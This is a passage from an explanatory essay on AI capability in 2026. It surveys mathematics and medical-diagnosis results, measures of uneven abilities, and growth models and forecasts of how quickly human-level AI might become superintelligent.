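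The successes also need to be weighed against the failures. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was part of a release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Any one of the best results would make a human mathematician's career, but the model still failed on most of the open problems it tried.

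AI systems have hardly any room left to improve on problems whose answers people already know. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

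### Diagnosis by asking questions

Medicine lacks a proof checker, but researchers can use past cases in which the diagnosis eventually became known. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before they settled on a diagnosis. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the results:

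| Cases | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 36%, with reference materials | 83% |
| More typical emergency cases | 47% | 80% |

MAI-DxO is a form of amplification. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, while another looks for evidence against the top-ranked one.

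The journal's cases somewhat favour the system because doctors write up unusual cases, which a generalist would normally refer to a specialist. The emergency cases are closer to a generalist's daily work, and there the system's lead was smaller but still 33 percentage points. A hospital team with the right specialists would be harder to beat. In the simulation, the system also doesn't have to examine a frightened patient or notice a symptom that nobody wrote down. MAI-DxO has beaten the ordinary expert at one important part of medicine, but the study does not show how it would fare against the best.

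### Measuring unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how jagged a model's abilities are. For each task i, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these values across all tasks, after any beyond a limit such as 3 or −3 are cut off.

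The worked example uses only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.2 out of 15 on a mathematics contest, 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41%, 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. J is therefore about 1.5. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so J fell to 0.91.

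A smooth profile doesn't indicate high ability, since a model that is equally bad at everything has a J of zero. The cut-off is also a problem for measuring superintelligence, because at a limit of 3, a system slightly better than the top 0.13% of people gets the same score as one that outperforms the whole of humanity. If a model reached the limit on every task, J would be zero however uneven its abilities were above that level.

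The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the formula. *A Definition of AGI* divides mental ability into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and compares models with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 was especially weak at storing new long-term memories, an ability close to the continual learning that Byrnes doubts a model can get by imitation. Those models are now old, but the example shows how a model can score well in a contest and still lack an ability most people take for granted.

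For the models of late 2026, the clearest measured weaknesses are in judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and in the TASTE experiment, models were poor at picking the safety proposals that experienced researchers preferred.

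The unevenness appears within a single job too. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves a finished model to users. The last figure is surprising because code is supposed to be what models do best. Evidently, being able to run and test an answer doesn't make every programming job easy. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents struggle to plan experiments and that their seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

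There is less current evidence of mental tasks on which the best models do worse than an ordinary adult. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, mishandles ring-shaped groups of stones, a mistake that a novice can learn to avoid, but it is a specialised program. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models which solve the hardest mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding. That is a reasonable guess from the pattern so far, and it is testable.

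### How wide is the human range?

If the gap in intelligence between an ordinary person and the most intelligent people is small, an AI system that reaches the ordinary level should soon pass the highest. Yudkowsky argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the gap is small. He wrote that the scale of intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein because people deal only with other people. On a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and minds not yet built, the two would be almost at the same point, because their brains have the same parts and nearly the same design.

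AI Impacts, a research project that studies the history of AI, approached the question differently, by looking up how long machines took to cross the human range at particular tasks. Its pages, most of them from 2020, give these times:

| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best | More than 30 years |
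| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | Beginner to top professional | About 21 years |
| Detecting eye disease caused by diabetes | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

These records are evidence against the idea that machines must pass quickly through the human range. For decades, chess programs were better than most players but worse than the best ones. But the time machines take to cross the range depends on the pace of research and of computer hardware as well as on the width of the range. If chips had improved twice as fast, chess programs would presumably have crossed it sooner, even though the gap in skill between Kasparov and a beginner would have been the same.

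Yudkowsky's argument is about the design of brains, and the records are about performance, so both could be right. Somebody who takes up chess as a child and becomes a grandmaster crosses most of the human range of skill with one brain. Much of the range at any skilled task must therefore come from knowledge and practice. A language model gets much of that knowledge from text before anyone trains it on a particular skill, and it can practise very quickly where a program can check the results. This suggests that AI would cross the human range faster in mathematics than in chess.

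In July 2025 the best models matched the strongest school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sixteen months later, one of their successors did most of the final work on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. Yudkowsky remarked that a week before the proof, forecasters had still expected it around 2035. But mathematics is close to an ideal case for such progress. In choosing research projects, models have barely begun to move through the range of human ability, and nobody knows whether they will progress as quickly.

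### Which thresholds current systems meet

AI passed the best individual at board games years ago, and it has now done so on certain kinds of mathematical problem. On a few of these problems, it has also outdone an entire field. The field had far longer than the ten years that Genewein and colleagues allow the imaginary experts in their definition, although there were never tens of thousands of number theorists working on the Riemann hypothesis at once. But the definition requires a system to win reliably, and a success rate of about 9% on open problems makes this hard to claim even within mathematics. AI is further from meeting the human obsolescence standard, because Alpöge's choice of direction seems to have mattered a great deal.

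Models have reached a lower threshold, beating a trained professional, in more areas, including many well-specified programming tasks and simulated diagnosis. They haven't reached it across all of an AI researcher's work, or even across the coding. An automated coder, as the AI Futures Project uses the term, would have to be able to replace a leading company's whole coding staff. OpenAI's agents, working without help, still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

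No current system meets a definition that requires superiority at virtually all mental tasks. Current systems therefore fall short of the top level on the 2023 ladder from Morris and her colleagues, the AI Futures Project's final milestone, and the standard of Genewein and colleagues. They also fall short of Bostrom's speed form, because a fast system that can't judge a research proposal can't do everything a human intellect can. The general threshold they come closest to meeting is the US bill's "most domains". They probably meet it already if "human" means the average person and the domains are school and university subjects, but they don't if it means an expert and the domains include running a research group.

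## Growth models and forecasts: how long from human-level to superintelligent

Once AI systems can do all of AI research as well as people do, superintelligence might follow within months or only after decades. Nobody has observed this interval, so the evidence consists of growth models, which economists first built to study human inventors, and forecasts, many of which rely on similar models.

### The returns to research

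Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The simplest model sets both to 1 at the start and assumes that

$$S = E^{\,r}.$$

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times software gets twice as good for each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good.

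While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire them. Once AI systems do it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. New effort then arrives in proportion to S:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = c\,S$$

where c is a constant. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a loop of this kind, in which the stock of chips never changes.

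To double S, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the effort also arrives twice as fast, because the software is twice as good. If T_n is the time that the n-th doubling takes, then

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}.$$

This ratio is below 1 when r is above 1, so progress speeds up. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

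Suppose the first doubling takes six months. At r = 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much effort as the one before and takes 0.79 times as long. The second takes 4.8 months, the third takes 3.8, and the infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort as the one before and takes 1.35 times as long. The first three take 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months, and the series has no finite sum.

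| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until software is 1,000 times as good | Time until it is a million times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | About 550 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |

The terms here are waiting times, so a finite sum means that infinitely many doublings would fit into a limited period. In Turing's comparison with an atomic pile, the terms were ideas, so a finite sum meant that the reaction died away.

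S measures efficiency, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency isn't a thousandfold gain in intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) suggests that models like this one describe a "labour explosion", because they model growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. He thinks the model may be a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. A thousand times as many researchers of middling ability would still satisfy few definitions of superintelligence, so using S to forecast a date for superintelligence requires a further assumption about how efficiency translates into ability.

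### Why no real process reaches the limit

At r = 1.5, the formula makes S infinite after 29 months, which is physically impossible, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it. He emphasizes generation time most, meaning the time AI systems take to design, train and deploy a successor. The curve can become vertical only if generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes at least a week, at most about 126 fit into 29 months, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

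Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord's example is a system whose capability A grows at the rate A log A. If A starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it is finite at every moment. Forecasters who use the power-law model miss this possibility, because in that model all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

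Software also has a best possible form for any given set of chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. The model could still be accurate over a very wide range before then. Nobody knows how many doublings will happen before software gets close to its limits, or before the generation time stops shrinking, and those are the numbers that matter in practice.

### The Hinton–Bengio estimate

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) combines a model of this type with data on past AI progress. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The values of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing papers in each.

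The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, high enough for progress to accelerate, but they are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow.

Chan and colleagues use a more flexible version of the model:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

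A is the quality of the software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much research speeds up as L grows, and β describes how much harder improvements get as A grows. If L grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The average estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the last.

Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

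This calculation looks optimistic about speed for two reasons. First, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people duplicate each other's work. The figure may be high because companies bought more chips while they hired, which made each researcher seem more productive. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. Second, software would be doubling every two weeks by the end of the 17 months, although training a leading model can now take three months or more.

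Chan and colleagues acknowledge such frictions, listing diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time. The 17-month estimate assumes that r stays constant and that none of the other frictions slows progress.

Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Models can replace some of this text by practising on problems with checkable answers. AI research partly suits this method, because an agent can change some training code and measure the result. Biology suits it less, because feedback comes from slow and noisy experiments. One possible way around long training runs is to keep improving a single model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far this can go.

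*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks that resist automation. Its model includes a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation longest, so the required speed hasn't been measured yet.

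They take the loop seriously despite all this because the possible workforce is so large. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a day. If AI systems reached expert level and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people the leading companies employ.

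### A loop five to ten times too weak

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam reached a very different conclusion in the same week. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away". If the loop sustains itself at a strength of 1, his estimate puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. On the simplest reading, using Turing's sum 1 + k + k² + … with k as the loop's strength, an improvement worth 10 points would then lead to only 1.1 to 2.5 further points through self-improvement.

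Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that nine economists published in July 2026. Chan and colleagues cite the same paper for their view that the newest systems are probably getting close to the threshold. Two of its authors work at METR, and in a note about the paper METR (2026) calls its estimates "very loose" and a first draft. The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to put into the equations:

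| Input | Chan and colleagues | Naam |
|---|---|---|
| How much research AI does | All of it | What company data show it doing in 2026 |
| Returns to research | Past progress per researcher | Rising cost of progress in people, chips and money |
| Computing power | Fixed, and assumed not to limit progress | Has to grow exponentially to keep up the pace |
| Recent acceleration | Not used to estimate r | None visible by September |

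The first row makes the biggest difference. A loop can be weak today because people still do the slowest parts of the work, then become much stronger once they don't have to. Naam's evidence about current systems can't rule this out. But Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r come from years in which computing power grew enormously, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the chips. Chan and colleagues agree that r could be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. They also give reasons it could be higher, such as improvements after the main training, which most estimates leave out.

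Naam's last input now looks outdated, since METR found in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Naam has since found some new support for his view. He reports that OpenAI's agents improved far more slowly between June and October than predicted by the forecasts he compares them with, measured by the length of real research tasks they complete 80% of the time. Both findings can be true, because METR's estimate mainly concerns well-specified tasks.

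More data would help settle the argument. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate r properly.

### Chips for experiments

A million AI researchers with nothing to run their experiments on might get very little done. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can stand in for computing power. They used a standard formula from economics, which in its simplest form gives research output as

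$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose K and L both start at 1 and labour grows a thousandfold while the chips stay the same. If σ is 2, output grows 266 times. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, however many more researchers join.

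Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the formula. Their result depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, which suggests that some experiments do have to grow. But researchers have also predicted the performance of large models from very small ones. Data from four companies over eleven years is not enough to decide between these cases.

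Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have always reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more and more experiments. This works only if experiments can stay the same size. Chan and colleagues point out that if experiments have to grow with the largest models, the number of worthwhile experiments the chips can run stays the same, because an algorithm that halves the compute for an experiment also lets the company train a model that is effectively twice as large.

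A better reply is that good researchers waste fewer experiments. If AI systems could predict which nine of every ten ideas would fail, the same chips could test ten times as many good ones. The evidence on whether they can is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, but in the TASTE experiment the best model barely beat chance at picking the safety proposals that experienced researchers preferred.

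### Harder ideas and the proportionality premise

Research usually gets harder as a field matures, because people find the easy ideas first. In the best-known example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find too, and observe that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last.

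The growth model already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more effort than the one before, yet progress still accelerates. In the chip example, transistor counts doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so r was around 5 even though ideas had become much harder to find. The loop can sustain itself only if difficulty rises more slowly than the supply of researchers.

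Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* doubts that the supply of useful research will grow that fast. It argues that as a company puts more agents on a problem, they repeat and lose more of each other's work, so progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential. In Chan and colleagues' model, this would mean a lower λ. With λ at 0.5 instead of 1.40 and β unchanged, r would be about 0.5 and the loop would fade quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in a few years by working very persistently on ideas within easy reach. But computers can't check a research plan the way they can check a proof.

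In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that people will build human-level AI, that the same methods will then produce AI more intelligent than any human, and that this AI will lead to systems as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice. The last step depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence yield proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

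Suppose each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations, the latest system is 117 times as intelligent as the first. If the gains are instead 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never gets much above 21%, even though every system still improves on its designer. So Chalmers needs the premise that gains hold up from one generation to the next, not just that smarter systems are better designers.

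The growth model shows how the premise could fail. It assumes a form of proportionality, in which software that is twice as good does twice as much research. But at r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last, so progress still slows down. Chalmers's argument also gives no timetable on its own. Fifty generations would take about a year if each lasted a week, but more than twelve years if each lasted three months.

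In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, rejects the assumption of sustained growth. The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that this would require rapid growth over a long period, which is hard to sustain because ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and hardware has physical limits. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest, steady gains in performance.

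The last point depends a good deal on the scale used. Chess programs gained Elo points at a fairly steady rate as computers improved exponentially, which is a poor return if progress is measured in Elo. But every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so those odds rose exponentially too. Without an agreed scale of intelligence, there is no way to tell which description is right.

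Thorstad's other points are strong objections to endless growth but weaker objections to a short burst. Muehlhauser (2012) argues that an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Ten doublings might be enough, and a process can double ten times and then stall. Whether it would get that far depends on r and the bottlenecks, which we can't quantify by philosophical argument.

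### Forecasts of the interval

Forecasters have estimated the length of this interval for more than a decade, though they have defined its start and end differently. In the survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 to assume that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then estimated the chance that machines would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years. In 2022, the research project AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question about machines "vastly better" than humans at all professions, and the median answer was 60% within 30 years.

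Tom Davidson, a co-author of the paper with Hinton and Bengio, built an earlier model of the transition. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, the transition in his model starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could automate all of them. The median estimate for its length was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. For most of that period, AI is still helping people.

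The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) is the most detailed attempt to forecast the interval. Its central dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, as reported by 一色 (Isshiki) in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* These dates are a little over three years apart, but the most likely gap may be longer or shorter.

| Date | Source | From | To | Central estimate |
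|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Survey of 170 respondents | Typical human level in most professions | Far above every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | Better and cheaper than workers at every task | Vastly better at all professions | 60% within 30 years |
| 2023 | Davidson's model | Able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Able to automate all of them | 2.9 years |
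| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Full automation of coding | Much better than the best humans | About 3 years |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. By August, his median forecast had moved to November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. The same update also changed the model so that AI systems must be trained before they benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

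METR then published a report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the report to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of the forecasters now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen in 2027, the gap between them is less than a year. In a simple model by Davidson, which they include, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software alone can drive an explosion.

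These forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate of the speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. To update the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the AI researcher. Those histories rely on extreme assumptions within the model, so an error in METR's figure, which is based on evidence the public can't see, would shift the dates. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Adding an assumption that the speed-up was only 1.2 times in May also slowed the model's forecasts.

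Other close observers of the field disagree about how far to accept such forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), thinks some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she wants far more and better evidence. Mother Jones adds that even in AI safety circles, most people expect the most extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

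Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about timelines, so the interviews give no common estimate of how long the process would take.

Much of the difference between forecasts comes from when they start counting. AI can speed up research for years before it can replace every researcher, and the more it does so, the less progress remains to be made after full automation. A forecast of a few months from full automation to superintelligence is therefore compatible with a much longer transition, counted from when AI first did a useful share of the research.
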